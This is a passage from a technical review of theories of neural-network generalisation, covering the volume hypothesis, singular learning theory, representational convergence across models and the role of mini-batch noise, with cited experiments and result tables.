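*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that random draws can fail. It studies the reconstruction of a low-rank matrix from a few measurements, using a product of weight matrices. As the matrices get wider, random draws that fit the measurements become no better at predicting the rest than draws that ignore the data. Their predictions become nearly perfect as the product gets longer, at least for linear networks with suitably normalised weights. This is because a product of many random matrices is close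 to rank one, so depth creates a bias toward low rank before any fitting to data. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent did well throughout. Depth helped random draws here, but Peleg and Hein saw the opposite in image classifiers, so neither result supports a general rule about architecture.

The amount of data may explain some of the disagreement. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to 600 training images in ten classes, far more than Guess & Check can handle. Their networks had roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, almost all restricted to +1 or −1. They used a random walk, which took more than three weeks in some runs, that flipped a few weights at a time and steered away from combinations of training and test accuracy it had visited often. They could then infer how many weight settings produce each combination from how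 strongly the walk had to be steered to visit all combinations equally often.

For their base network on MNIST, the test accuracies were:

| Training images | Typical random fit | Mini-batch training | Full-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that volume becomes the main factor as data accumulate. Mini-batch training's lead over random draws shrank between 30 and 600 images in all six combinations of network and dataset, but it was still 7 to 12 percentage points at 600. Between 300 and 600 images it grew slightly in three of the six. Full-batch training usually did at least as well as mini-batches, so the lead does not depend on gradient noise. The trend is compatible with the good match that Mingard and colleagues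 found at 10,000 images, but connecting the two requires a large extrapolation from binary weights to ordinary ones.

### Free energy and the local learning coefficient

The volume argument treats all fitting weights alike, and in its simplest form it cannot compare a perfect fit with a slightly worse one. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, can. It gives each weight setting w a posterior probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−n·L(w)), where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss per example. The free energy of a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight, so the most probable region has the lowest free energy. For large n it is roughly

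F ≈ n·L + λ·log n,

where L is now the lowest loss in the region and λ is its local learning coefficient.

The coefficient measures how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as we demand a loss closer to the minimum. If the loss near its minimum is w², it is below 0.0001 for w between −0.01 and 0.01, an interval of width 0.02. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has width 0.2. For a general limit ε, the widths are proportional to ε^½ and ε^¼, and these exponents are the two values of λ. The second minimum has the lower λ and is more degenerate, meaning that the weight can move further without much effect on the loss. The posterior concentrates on settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm gives the term λ·log n.

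When the loss rises quadratically in some directions and stays exactly flat in all others, λ is half the number of directions in which it rises. The incoming weights of a neuron with no outgoing weight are typical flat directions. This measure of degeneracy does not change under an invertible smooth change of variables, such as a rescaling of ReLU units. Mingard and colleagues point out that the same rescaling can make common measures of flatness arbitrarily large or small without changing the function.

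Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 2, and a complex one has a loss of 0.05 and λ = 5. Leaving out constant terms, their free energies are:

| Examples n | Simple solution | Complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.2 | 28.0 |
| 352 | 46.9 | 46.9 |
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 84.5 |

With 100 examples, the posterior makes the simple solution nearly 7,000 times as probable as the complex one, even though the simple one has twice the loss. With 1,000 examples, the complex solution is about five trillion times as probable. The preference switches near 352 examples, because n·L grows linearly with n while λ·log n grows only logarithmically. This switch is called a Bayesian phase transition. Here n is the number of examples, and the theory does not cover training steps.

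### Polygons in the toy model of superposition

The toy model of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and co-authors introduced in 2022, is small enough that the theory can be checked on it. In the version with six features and two hidden dimensions, each input has one active feature with a value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the six feature values x to two numbers, Wx, and reconstructs them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each column of W is a direction in the plane that represents one feature. Six directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to each other, so the network must either use overlapping directions for some features or leave some features out.

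*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives the exact loss for inputs of this kind. It proves that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the gradient is zero, if there are enough features to fill the corners. With six features, the possibilities are squares, pentagons and the hexagon, along with variants that differ in their biases.

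The hexagon represents all six features, but its neighbouring directions are only 60° apart, so when a feature has the value 1, the network outputs 1.13 for it and 0.25 for each of its two neighbours. The pentagon represents only five features, in directions 72° apart. The corresponding outputs are 1.09 and 0.14, but the sixth output is always zero. The average loss over all inputs is 0.0687 for the pentagon and 0.0482 for the hexagon. The missing feature accounts for 0.0556 of the pentagon's loss. On the other five features, the pentagon's loss is about a third of the hexagon's.

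The pentagon has a lower learning coefficient λ than the hexagon, 7 against 8.5. The hexagon fixes the three numbers that give the sixth feature's direction and bias, while the pentagon leaves them free within limits, which lowers λ by 3/2. The theory therefore predicts that the posterior will shift from the pentagon to the hexagon as the number of examples passes about 600. Chen, Lau and colleagues sampled the posterior numerically, using ten datasets of each size, and saw the shift between 600 and 700. Below about 400 examples their classification of the samples became uncertain, and they warn against giving much weight to the agreement with theory in that range.

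They then trained the model with SGD on 1,000 examples, in batches of 20. The loss stayed for long periods on plateaus at the losses of the known critical points, with sudden drops between them. The estimated learning coefficient, a measure of complexity, rose with each drop. In one observed sequence, the model went from a variant of the square to the pentagon, and then to a pentagon whose sixth output is the constant 1/12, the average value of the missing feature.

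The choice of starting points helped produce these staircases. In the first set of runs, training began close to a square so that it would pass through solutions with high loss. In the second set, 400 runs began at samples from the posterior for 100 examples. The estimates of λ were also rough, and were negative at some highly degenerate points, although their order was right.

The theory does not predict which feature the pentagon omits. All six features have the same distribution, so the six possible pentagons have the same loss and the same λ, and only the starting weights and the mini-batches can determine which one forms. The same problem arises in larger networks when neurons come to share features by chance.

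### A posterior is not a training path

The posterior depends on the volume of every region, however hard it is to reach, whereas SGD follows one path and can get stuck. In the toy model with 1,000 examples, the posterior already puts more weight on the hexagon, yet Chen, Lau and colleagues never observed SGD moving there from the pentagon. They suggest that such a step may be very improbable, and that distance or high barriers in the loss can separate two regions. The pentagon with the constant sixth output is a clearer case. It has the same λ as the hexagon and a 28% higher loss, so the two-term formula ranks it below the hexagon for any number of examples, but SGD reached it. Stochastic collapse would be another reason for SGD to remain at a degenerate point longer than the posterior does.

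Chen, Lau and colleagues propose a weaker claim, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that whenever SGD moves from one critical point to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some number of examples. The hypothesis allows the posterior to make switches that SGD does not, so the missing step to the hexagon does not refute it. Their analysis supports the hypothesis for all but two of the transitions they saw, and is inconclusive for those two. Even if the hypothesis is correct, it only limits which steps SGD can take and does not predict which step a given run will take, or when.

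Mingard and colleagues reply that SGD might find high-volume functions early, even if it never settles into the posterior, for the same reason that random mutation in models of evolution tends to find common structures first: there are more ways to reach them. This would fit their experiments, most of which stopped at the first perfect fit, better than any argument about long-run behaviour.

Later theory tries to state when the long-run match should hold. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) argues that SGD approximates a version of the posterior if the steps are small, the batches are much smaller than the dataset, and the gradient noise varies little from one weight setting to another. The last condition conflicts with the accounts in the previous two sections, where the strength of the noise depends on the weights. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick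 and De Baerdemacker (2025) instead treat late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are hard to enter. They conclude that SGD's local steady state is a posterior adjusted for how accessible each region is, and report supporting experiments on several models and datasets. Since accessibility depends on the path, they accept much of the objection by making this adjustment.

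*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) mathematically analyses gradient descent with a small step size and added random noise. Among solutions with the same minimal loss, the noise moves the weights towards the more degenerate ones, and this pull grows without limit as the weights approach them. This result gives a dynamical mechanism for the preference for low λ, but only for artificial noise, which is simpler than mini-batch noise.

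*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) makes the comparison closest to current language models. It develops a Bayesian theory of copy heads, parts of a transformer that copy earlier items in a sequence. The posterior's predictions agree with successful runs of networks trained by Adam, but the comparison leaves out runs that got stuck in worse minima. The path of training would have made the most difference in those runs.

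## The view that task and data leave few solutions

The explanations so far assume that many solutions achieve low loss and that something else determines which one training finds. The remaining view is that a demanding task allows so few solutions that the optimiser hardly matters. The best evidence for this view is that networks with different architectures and training data represent their inputs in similar ways. However, a bias in SGD could produce the same similarity, even on an easy task that allows many solutions.

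### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are likewise shadows of the same events, so a network that models either well enough has to recover the structure of those events.

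Two networks can have different numbers of hidden units, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network places close together. For every input, they list its k nearest neighbours in each network and compute the fraction that the two lists share. The average over all inputs is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is 1 if the lists always match.

They applied this measure to 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training sets. Models that did well on many test tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. They then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models trained only on text. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models. CLIP, a vision model trained on images with captions, aligned more closely with the language models than the other vision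 models did, but its alignment fell after further training on ImageNet classification, a narrower task.

### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. The first is that every training example and every task adds a constraint, so fewer representations can work for a hundred tasks than for ten. They regard next-word prediction as many tasks at once. The second is that larger networks can express more representations. If a task has one best representation, two small networks may both be unable to express it and fall short in different ways, while two large networks can both reach it.

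The third is simplicity bias. A network with a billion weights could fit the same data with a more complicated representation, so task and capacity alone do not guarantee agreement. Huh and colleagues suppose that deep networks are biased toward simple fits and that this bias grows with network size. They name explicit penalties, such as weight decay, and implicit bias as possible sources. Part of their explanation therefore relies on the kind of selection that the previous sections describe.

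The argument from many tasks is also incomplete. Adding a task rules out functions that fail at it, but networks that compute the same function with different hidden layers perform equally well on any task that depends only on their outputs.

For some objectives this gap closes, because the loss depends directly on the representation. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together from those drawn at random. It judges each pair by the inner product of the two representations. Huh and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the best possible inner product for observations a and b is, up to a constant,

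PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))],

the pointwise mutual information. If red and orange appear together four times as often as chance would predict, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. A full set of inner products determines a representation up to rotation and reflection, so the objective leaves the optimiser little to choose in that layer. The layers before it remain free.

If every event produced exactly one image and one sentence, any two images would occur together as often as their matching sentences, and contrastive learners trained on either would find the same inner products. Huh and colleagues tested this with colours and found that co-occurrence in CIFAR-10 images and in text gave roughly the same arrangement, which also resembled how people perceive colours. Real captions leave out most of what an image contains, which should limit the agreement. In a further test, alignment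 between language and vision models increased as the captions became more detailed.

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) studies artificial languages whose grammars share higher-level rules but differ in lower-level ones. It trains small transformers on these languages and also calculates predictions from belief propagation, an algorithm that solves next-word prediction optimally for them. This calculation involves no training, so any agreement it predicts between languages must come from the grammatical rules they share.

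### Harder tasks and minimal networks

Cao and Yamins argued informally for the contravariance principle, which holds that, for a network of fixed size, a harder task has a smaller set of solutions, and any two of them are more likely to be alike. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) later turned the principle into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*, aiming to explain why artificial networks resemble the brain.

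Task difficulty here means the smallest number of units that a layer must use to reach a given loss. A ReLU unit is in use if some inputs switch it on, others switch it off, and the next layer reads it. Under the theorem, if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's representation into the other's at two adjacent layers, the units in use at the earlier layer must match one to one, apart from rescaling.

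An example with two units shows why. Their summed inputs are z₁ and z₂ in one network, and z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ in another. A linear map turns the first pair into the second. After the ReLU, the first network's response bends where z₁ or z₂ is zero, while the second's bends where z₁ and z₂ are equal or opposite. A linear map cannot move these bends, so the representations no longer match linearly at the next layer. If they do match there, the units must already have matched before the ReLU. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that for two minimal networks on a hard enough task, a linear match at the last layer implies a linear match at every earlier layer.

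These results are closer to what interpretability researchers want than a similarity score is, because they concern individual units. But they guarantee little unless the networks have few units beyond those the task requires. The guaranteed fraction of matching units is the number the task requires divided by the width of the layer. If a task requires 20 units, at least 80% match in a layer of 25, but only 2% are guaranteed to match in a layer of 1,000.

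Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to agree more, while the guarantee of Yamins and Nayebi weakens as networks grow. Both can be right if large networks use only a few distinct units, which is roughly what the collapse explanation claims. The argument from hard tasks would then also depend on training, or an explicit penalty, to select such solutions. Huang, Singh and colleagues found some direct support for contravariance in recurrent networks, where harder tasks made activity more similar across networks, although weights became less similar.

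### How similar the representations are

In the experiments of Huh and colleagues, the highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16 out of 1, which with k = 10 means that the two networks shared 1.6 of ten neighbours on average. For 1,024 unrelated pairs, chance would give about 0.01 for any one pair of layers, so the agreement is real, but most neighbours are not shared. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

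Other measures had seemed to show a stronger trend. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that network size inflates many of them. One such measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the inner products of all pairs of inputs at once. If two representations consist of independent random numbers and have as many dimensions as there are inputs, linear CKA is still about 0.5. With eight times as many dimensions as inputs, it is about 0.9. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers also inflates scores more for deeper networks, because they have more pairs to search.

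To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images and repeated the whole comparison, including the search over layers. They then kept only the amount by which the real score exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or the overall geometry.

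*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that only neighbourhoods converge. It points out that the earlier comparison changed two things at once, because the local measure ignored distances and the global ones used them. The paper's own global measure also ignores distances. It finds each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two networks share. This overlap also increased with model capacity after the same correction.

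When You and colleagues required the distances to match as well, the trend flattened at both scales. Some of their settings were very strict. At the middle setting, a link whose length differed by 1% between the networks counted for 37% of its full weight, and one that differed by 10% counted for less than 0.01%. The looser settings, which allow approximate agreement, are therefore more informative about whether geometry converges.

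Neither result shows that networks share features in the sense of directions or neurons. Two networks may both give similar representations to a photograph of a dog and one of a wolf, but use different neurons to do so.

### The same agreement from a preference of SGD

Ziyin and Chuang explain alignment without a demanding task. Their model is a stack of D trainable linear layers inside a larger network,

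f(x) = M_out·W_D···W₁·M_in·x,

where M_out and M_in are fixed invertible matrices that stand for the layers after and before the stack. The targets are Vx plus random label noise. Each network receives its own version of the inputs, Zx, where Z is another invertible matrix. Two layers are perfectly aligned if the inner products between the activities for any two inputs agree up to one constant factor, which means that the representations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

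Most of the lowest-loss solutions of this model are not aligned, as a case with two layers and no fixed matrices illustrates. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ be uncorrelated with variance 1, and let each of the two targets be the corresponding input plus independent noise of variance 1. The first layer computes (a·x₁, b·x₂), and the second divides these values by a and b. All non-zero values of a and b give the same loss, but they give different hidden layers. When a and b are both 1, the input (0, 0) is closer in the hidden layer to (1, 0) than to (0, 1.5), at distances of 1 and 1.5. When a is 2 and b is still 1, the first distance becomes 2, so (0, 1.5) is closer.

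Inserting an invertible matrix T and its inverse between two layers leaves the output unchanged, as in the linear networks discussed earlier. But it destroys the alignment with another network unless T is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection or an overall change of scale. Most invertible matrices don't have this form, so almost all lowest-loss solutions are unaligned.

Ziyin and Chuang then use the modified loss, which adds to the original loss a penalty on the mean squared gradient of single examples. They let the step size η go to zero, so that the penalty serves only to rank the solutions that already have the lowest loss. At these solutions the remaining errors are the label noise, so the gradients do not vanish. In the example, their mean squared size is

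8·(a² + b² + 1/a² + 1/b²).

This is 50 when a = 2 and b = 1 and reaches its minimum of 32 when a and b both have size 1. The penalty thus selects one representation, apart from changes of sign, out of infinitely many that fit equally well.

### The gradient-balance step

The proof moves along the symmetry and checks when the penalty stops falling. Multiply the incoming weights of a hidden unit by e^λ and its outgoing weights by e^(−λ). The gradient for the incoming weights then shrinks by the factor e^(−λ), and the gradient for the outgoing weights grows by e^λ. The penalty becomes

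A·e^(−2λ) + B·e^(2λ) + a constant,

where A and B are the mean squared gradients for the incoming and outgoing weights before the move. This expression has a single minimum, at which the two terms are equal. Any minimum of the modified loss must therefore be balanced, with equal mean squared gradients on both sides of every hidden unit. In the example with a = 2, the first unit's values are 2 on the incoming side and 32 on the outgoing side. At a = 1 both are 8.

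Ziyin and Chuang apply the same argument to changes that mix two hidden units. The balance then covers the correlations between gradients as well as their size, so the covariance of a layer's activities must be proportional to the covariance of the gradients that reach it. This step assumes that label noise is independent of the inputs. This condition and the requirement that the layers' product fits the targets together determine each hidden layer up to rotation and scale, and the result does not depend on the matrices M_out, M_in and Z. Every hidden layer of one network is therefore aligned with every hidden layer of the other, whatever their depths, widths and starting weights.

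To see how Z drops out, suppose a second network receives the first input in smaller units, as 10x₁. The penalty is now lowest when a and b are both about 2.7. All activities are larger, but the hidden layer still gives the two inputs equal weight, so the networks remain aligned.

Ziyin and Chuang argue that none of the three causes proposed by Huh and colleagues applies here. There is only one task, and all the solutions compute the same function, so they do not differ in capacity or simplicity. The claim about simplicity is debatable, because a preference for small gradients and activities could itself count as a preference for simplicity. The task still matters, because the target matrix V and the covariances of inputs and noise determine which representation the penalty selects.

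The theorems of Ziyin and Chuang and of Yamins and Nayebi use different standards of agreement. In the example, a linear map connects the hidden layers for any two choices of a and b, so the solutions agree by Yamins and Nayebi's looser standard regardless of what SGD does. Even their stricter standard allows each unit to have its own scale, and nearest neighbours depend on those scales. A hard task could therefore force two networks to have matching units, but their nearest neighbours could still differ unless something else sets the scales.

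### Where alignment breaks

The theorem concerns the modified loss, so it does not prove that SGD reaches the aligned solutions. Movement toward them should take on the order of 1/η² steps and requires noise that persists at the lowest loss, as in the second phase of training that Beneventano and colleagues describe.

The condition that the noise is independent of the inputs is restrictive. If the size of the remaining errors depends on the input, the minimisers are no longer perfectly aligned. Language violates this condition because some contexts almost determine the next word, while others allow many.

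Ziyin and Chuang list six further ways to break the alignment:

- Weight decay: if a weak penalty on squared weights replaces the gradient penalty, the network that receives 10x₁ settles at a ≈ 3.2 and b = 1, while the network that receives x₁ settles at 1 and 1.
- Gradient flow: with infinitesimal steps, certain differences between adjacent layers never change, so the representation depends on the starting weights.
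- Transformed targets: if one network's second target is ten times as large, noise included, its hidden layer gives the second input ten times as much weight as the first.
- Poor solutions: a network that gets stuck before reaching the lowest loss will not match one that reaches it.
- Different information: each network may see features that the other does not.
- Sharpness: the aligned solution may lie where the loss curves too steeply for the step size, so SGD cannot settle there.

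Weight decay is the most important of these in practice, because engineers use it for most large models. Two networks trained with it can still agree. In the example, both would settle at 3.2 and 1 if they both received 10x₁. Weight decay also selects one representation up to rotation, but that representation depends on the units of the inputs and the depth of the layer. Agreement between two runs on identical data could therefore come from the task, a preference for small weights, or a preference for small gradients.

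The theorem also predicts more agreement than real networks show. In the linear stack, every hidden layer carries the same representation up to a rotation. In trained vision networks, successive layers differ, and Yamins and Nayebi review evidence that they match successive areas of the visual cortex. The linear stack may be a fair model of part of a network, but it cannot describe a whole network.

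### Tests on trained networks

The companion paper, *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025), calls the push towards small gradients an entropic force, by analogy with forces in physics that come from random motion rather than energy. It extends the balance condition to ReLU networks and to the query and key matrices of attention layers. The most direct test trained a two-layer ReLU network with SGD on MNIST images, with noisy targets generated by another network. As training reduced the mean squared gradient, the two sides of each hidden unit came closer to balance. The degree of balance did not follow the training loss, so fitting the data better does not explain the balance.

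Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks on MNIST, with 128 units in each hidden layer. One network received the images, and the other received the same images multiplied by a random matrix. Every hidden layer of one network became almost perfectly aligned with every hidden layer of the other, in both linear and tanh networks. Alignment with the raw images was much weaker.

This striking result does not identify the cause. The networks were trained with Adam for five passes through the data, whereas the theorem concerns the long-run minimisers for SGD with a single step size. The task could also explain the result. Both networks had to sort images into the same ten classes, and any hidden layer that groups images by digit will have similar inner products.

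Ziyin and colleagues also compared vision transformers of different sizes that others had trained on ImageNet. Layers from different models had clearly positive CKA scores, and the scores were higher in later layers. Both accounts predict this, because all the models had learned the same task from the same dataset and nobody retrained them under other conditions. The comparison used batches of 300 images, fewer than the 768 or more dimensions in each layer. Gröger and colleagues showed that CKA is inflated at such a ratio unless it is corrected for chance similarity.

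A smaller experiment varied the batch size and weight decay while training pairs of two-layer networks, each with 100 hidden units, to imitate a teacher network. One network in each pair again received transformed inputs. Alignment did not depend on the batch size, but it disappeared when weight decay was large. The entropic account predicts both results. In that account, batch size changes the strength of the force but not where it is balanced. The task account also predicts that batch size has no effect, but it has more difficulty explaining why weight decay changed the representations when the task stayed the same. However, a large penalty can prevent a network from fitting its task, in which case the loss of alignment would not be evidence against the task account. In the runs without weight decay, alignment rose as the mean squared gradient fell and was less closely related to the loss,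 which favours the entropic account.

### An experiment to separate the accounts

Different runs usually share an optimiser, so they may learn the same features because of the optimiser rather than because the task forces them to. Training on more seeds with the same optimiser would not rule this out. Alignment has also been found to grow with ability, but more capable models tend to differ from weaker ones in size, data and length of training, and these differences could explain the growth.

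To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to keep the task fixed and change the training. They could train pairs of networks from different starting weights, without weight decay, on data with noisy targets, using mini-batch SGD for one group and full-batch gradient descent with very small steps for the other. Both groups would have to reach the same loss and give nearly the same outputs on new inputs. If the task determines the representation, pairs in both groups should be equally similar after correction for chance. If SGD selects it, pairs in the SGD group should align, while pairs in the full-batch group should still differ because of their starting weights. Repeating the comparison with harder tasks would show whether this gap between the groups shrinks, as contravariance predicts.

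A second test could start from a single trained ReLU network. Researchers would multiply the incoming weights of some hidden units by 3 and divide their outgoing weights by 3. The outputs would stay exactly the same, but many inputs would have new nearest neighbours in the hidden layer. Researchers would then continue training on the same task. If SGD restored the old neighbours and full-batch training left the new ones in place, the task could not have selected the original representation.

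## Is gradient noise needed?

If mini-batch noise selects the solution, removing the noise should change the result. The explanations based on the starting point, the loss surface and the task don't imply this, because they also apply to full-batch training.

### Matching SGD with the full batch

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, first with ordinary SGD and then with all the images in every step. They wanted to match SGD's accuracy without mini-batch noise, however much computing time that took.

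With the SGD settings unchanged, full-batch training did badly, but 300 passes through the data gave it only 300 updates, compared with 117,000 for SGD. Geiping and colleagues then trained for 3,000 passes and raised the step size slowly to a higher peak. They also clipped the gradient, which means shortening it whenever its length exceeds a limit, because full-batch training is prone to sudden jumps in the loss. Finally, they added the gradient penalty that Smith and colleagues had derived for mini-batch SGD. They computed it on fixed blocks of images, so it introduced no randomness. Accuracy on held-out images, averaged over five runs in most cases, rose at each stage:

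| Training | Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new step sizes | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| With clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With the penalty, blocks of 128 | 3,000 | 94.70% |
| With the step size doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| With blocks of 32 instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer training and clipping closed about nine-tenths of the accuracy gap without any substitute for gradient noise. By then the training loss was similar to that of SGD, so the solutions fitted the training data about equally well but still differed by two percentage points in accuracy. Adding the penalty and doubling the step size together removed this difference. Doubling the step size without the penalty slightly lowered accuracy, to 93.75%.

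Researchers who doubt the role of noise can point out that full-batch training matched SGD. Those who defend it can reply that Geiping and colleagues added a penalty, derived from the theory of noise, to reproduce its regularising effect. The penalty worked better on smaller blocks, as it should if it stands in for the noise of small batches. Adding it to ordinary SGD raised accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, as would be expected if SGD already had the same effect.

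The two claims are compatible, because mini-batches have an average effect as well as a random one. In the diagonal network, two examples with opposite slopes shrank an unneeded weight by 1% over two steps of SGD. Full-batch gradient descent with the penalty on single examples shrinks the same weight by 0.5% per step, so it reaches the same value without randomness. SGD itself needs little randomness. When Geiping and colleagues repeated the same mini-batches in the same order on every pass, accuracy was still 95.25%. The experiment is therefore evidence against theories in which random jumps are essential, but not against those in which noise acts like an extra term in the loss.

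The runs in the table used random flips and crops of the images, which are another source of noise. Geiping and colleagues removed this noise by making ten altered copies of every image in advance. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%. With only the original images, full-batch training reached 89.17% and SGD, with a retuned step size, reached 90.07%. The full-batch recipe slightly beat SGD on three other architectures and came within about half a point of it on VGG-16.

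These experiments do not show which solution training selects. All the runs used weight decay, which may help select the solution with or without gradient noise. Equal accuracy is also weak evidence that two networks are similar. Two networks that each misclassify 4.3% of the images could disagree on as many as 8.6% of them, and even networks that agree on every image can have different hidden features.

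### When the network sees each example once

Engineers often train language models in a single pass, so the model sees each piece of text only once. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Implicit Bias* that noise does not select the solution in this setting. They propose that noiseless gradient descent follows a "golden path", and that SGD follows a noisy version of the same path, with the noise slowing its progress. The alternative, which they call a "fork in the road", is that noise sends training to a different region and a different function.

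They compared batch sizes in three settings:

- ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million synthetic images that resemble those in CIFAR-10
- ConvNeXt-T, another image classifier, on ImageNet
- GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on C4, a collection of web text

ImageNet is too small for single-pass training, so they approximated it with ten passes over randomly altered images. They also trained the same networks for many passes over smaller datasets of 50,000 images, 128,000 images and about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

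In the single-pass runs, larger batches gave a lower loss after the same number of steps. In the many-pass runs, larger batches were ahead at first, but then their loss levelled off and smaller batches overtook them. Comparing runs at the same number of steps is the right way to isolate noise, but it gives large batches more data. When Vyas and colleagues instead compared runs at the same number of examples, smaller batches did better on CIFAR-5m, because they allow more updates from the same data.

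Larger batches could also do better because lower noise leads the network to a different, better region. To test this, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 for 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, and then lowered the noise by switching to batches of 512. The loss fell sharply, then followed the curve of a network trained with batches of 512 throughout, but lagged by a fixed number of steps. On CIFAR-5m, there was no lag. If noise had led these networks into a worse region, they should not have recovered so quickly.

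Two networks can have the same loss but make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also compared output probabilities. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1.

For this test, they switched a ResNet-18 from batches of 32 to 512 after 1,500 of 12,000 steps and measured its distance, at equal loss, from a network trained on batches of 512 throughout. Soon after the switch, the two networks were about as far apart as two large-batch networks with different random starts. Networks that kept the small batches stayed further away. The pattern was the same for the language model and for CIFAR-5m runs that shared their starting weights.

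This is good evidence that, in these settings, noise has no lasting effect on a network's outputs beyond the usual variation between runs. It is weaker evidence about features, because Vyas and colleagues measured only outputs, though they write that noise does not significantly affect the learned representations. If two random starts lead to different features, noise could change the features just as much without affecting this comparison. They also acknowledge that the golden path does not hold for weights in any simple form, partly because neurons can die or swap places.

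Their supporting theorem doesn't cover the mechanism in dispute, because it assumes that the noise has the same strength everywhere. Under that assumption, SGD's average path on a quadratic loss is exactly the path of gradient descent. In the accounts of diagonal networks and stochastic collapse, the noise grows with the weight, so a typical run can differ greatly from the average.

The number of passes may matter because noise moves the network only slowly among solutions that already fit its data. Many passes leave time for this movement, as when SGD cleared irrelevant inputs from the first layer in the experiments of Beneventano and colleagues. In a single pass, the loss is often still falling when the data run out, so little time is left. The noise persists, though, because a text rarely determines its next word, so a much longer run might reach the slow phase.

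However, when training makes many passes over the data, the advantage of small batches may come partly from tuning. Vyas and colleagues used the same step size for different batch sizes in their main comparisons, but Geiping and colleagues had to change the settings to make full-batch training work.

### Batch size in language models

In practice, engineers want the lowest loss for a given amount of text. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, compared batch sizes on this basis. They trained three sizes of the language model OLMo2 in a single pass over C4 with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The small batches contained 32 or 64 sequences of text, and the large ones 512 or 2,048. In a third group of runs, the batch started small and grew as the weights moved away from their starting values. The losses on held-out text, averaged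 over three runs, were:

| Weights | Small batch | Large batch | Growing batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.461 | 3.514 | 3.435 |
| 600 million | 2.919 | 2.871 | 2.848 |
| 1 billion | 2.685 | 2.670 | 2.633 |

Growing batches gave the lowest loss at every model size, with less than a tenth of the updates that small batches needed. This fits the golden path hypothesis, in which noisy steps make early progress with little compute and less noisy steps work better later. In the largest model, small batches did slightly worse than large ones despite 32 times as many updates. Tuning cannot explain this, because Fazla and colleagues tuned the step size only for small batches and derived the others from it by a standard rule. But small batches beat large ones in the smallest model, so the best fixed batch size depends on the setting.

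When the amount of training text is fixed, smaller batches mean more updates as well as noisier gradients, so comparing batch sizes doesn't isolate the effect of noise. A toy simulation in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) compares 10 steps with little noise to 100 steps with a lot. The 10 steps have to be large, which makes momentum (a running average of past gradients) necessary, while the 100 small steps work without it. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that SGD can compete with Adam on models the size of GPT-2 if the batches are small and the momentum and clipping are well tuned. It concludes that gradient noise is important for explaining why Adam usually does better. Noise can therefore affect how well an optimiser works without determining which features the model learns.

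With Adam, the effect of noise also depends on the optimiser's memory. Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and two settings, β₁ and β₂, determine how far back these averages reach. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derive a correction to Adam's path that resembles the modified loss for SGD. Without noise, the correction penalises the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss, with a strength proportional to

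β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂).

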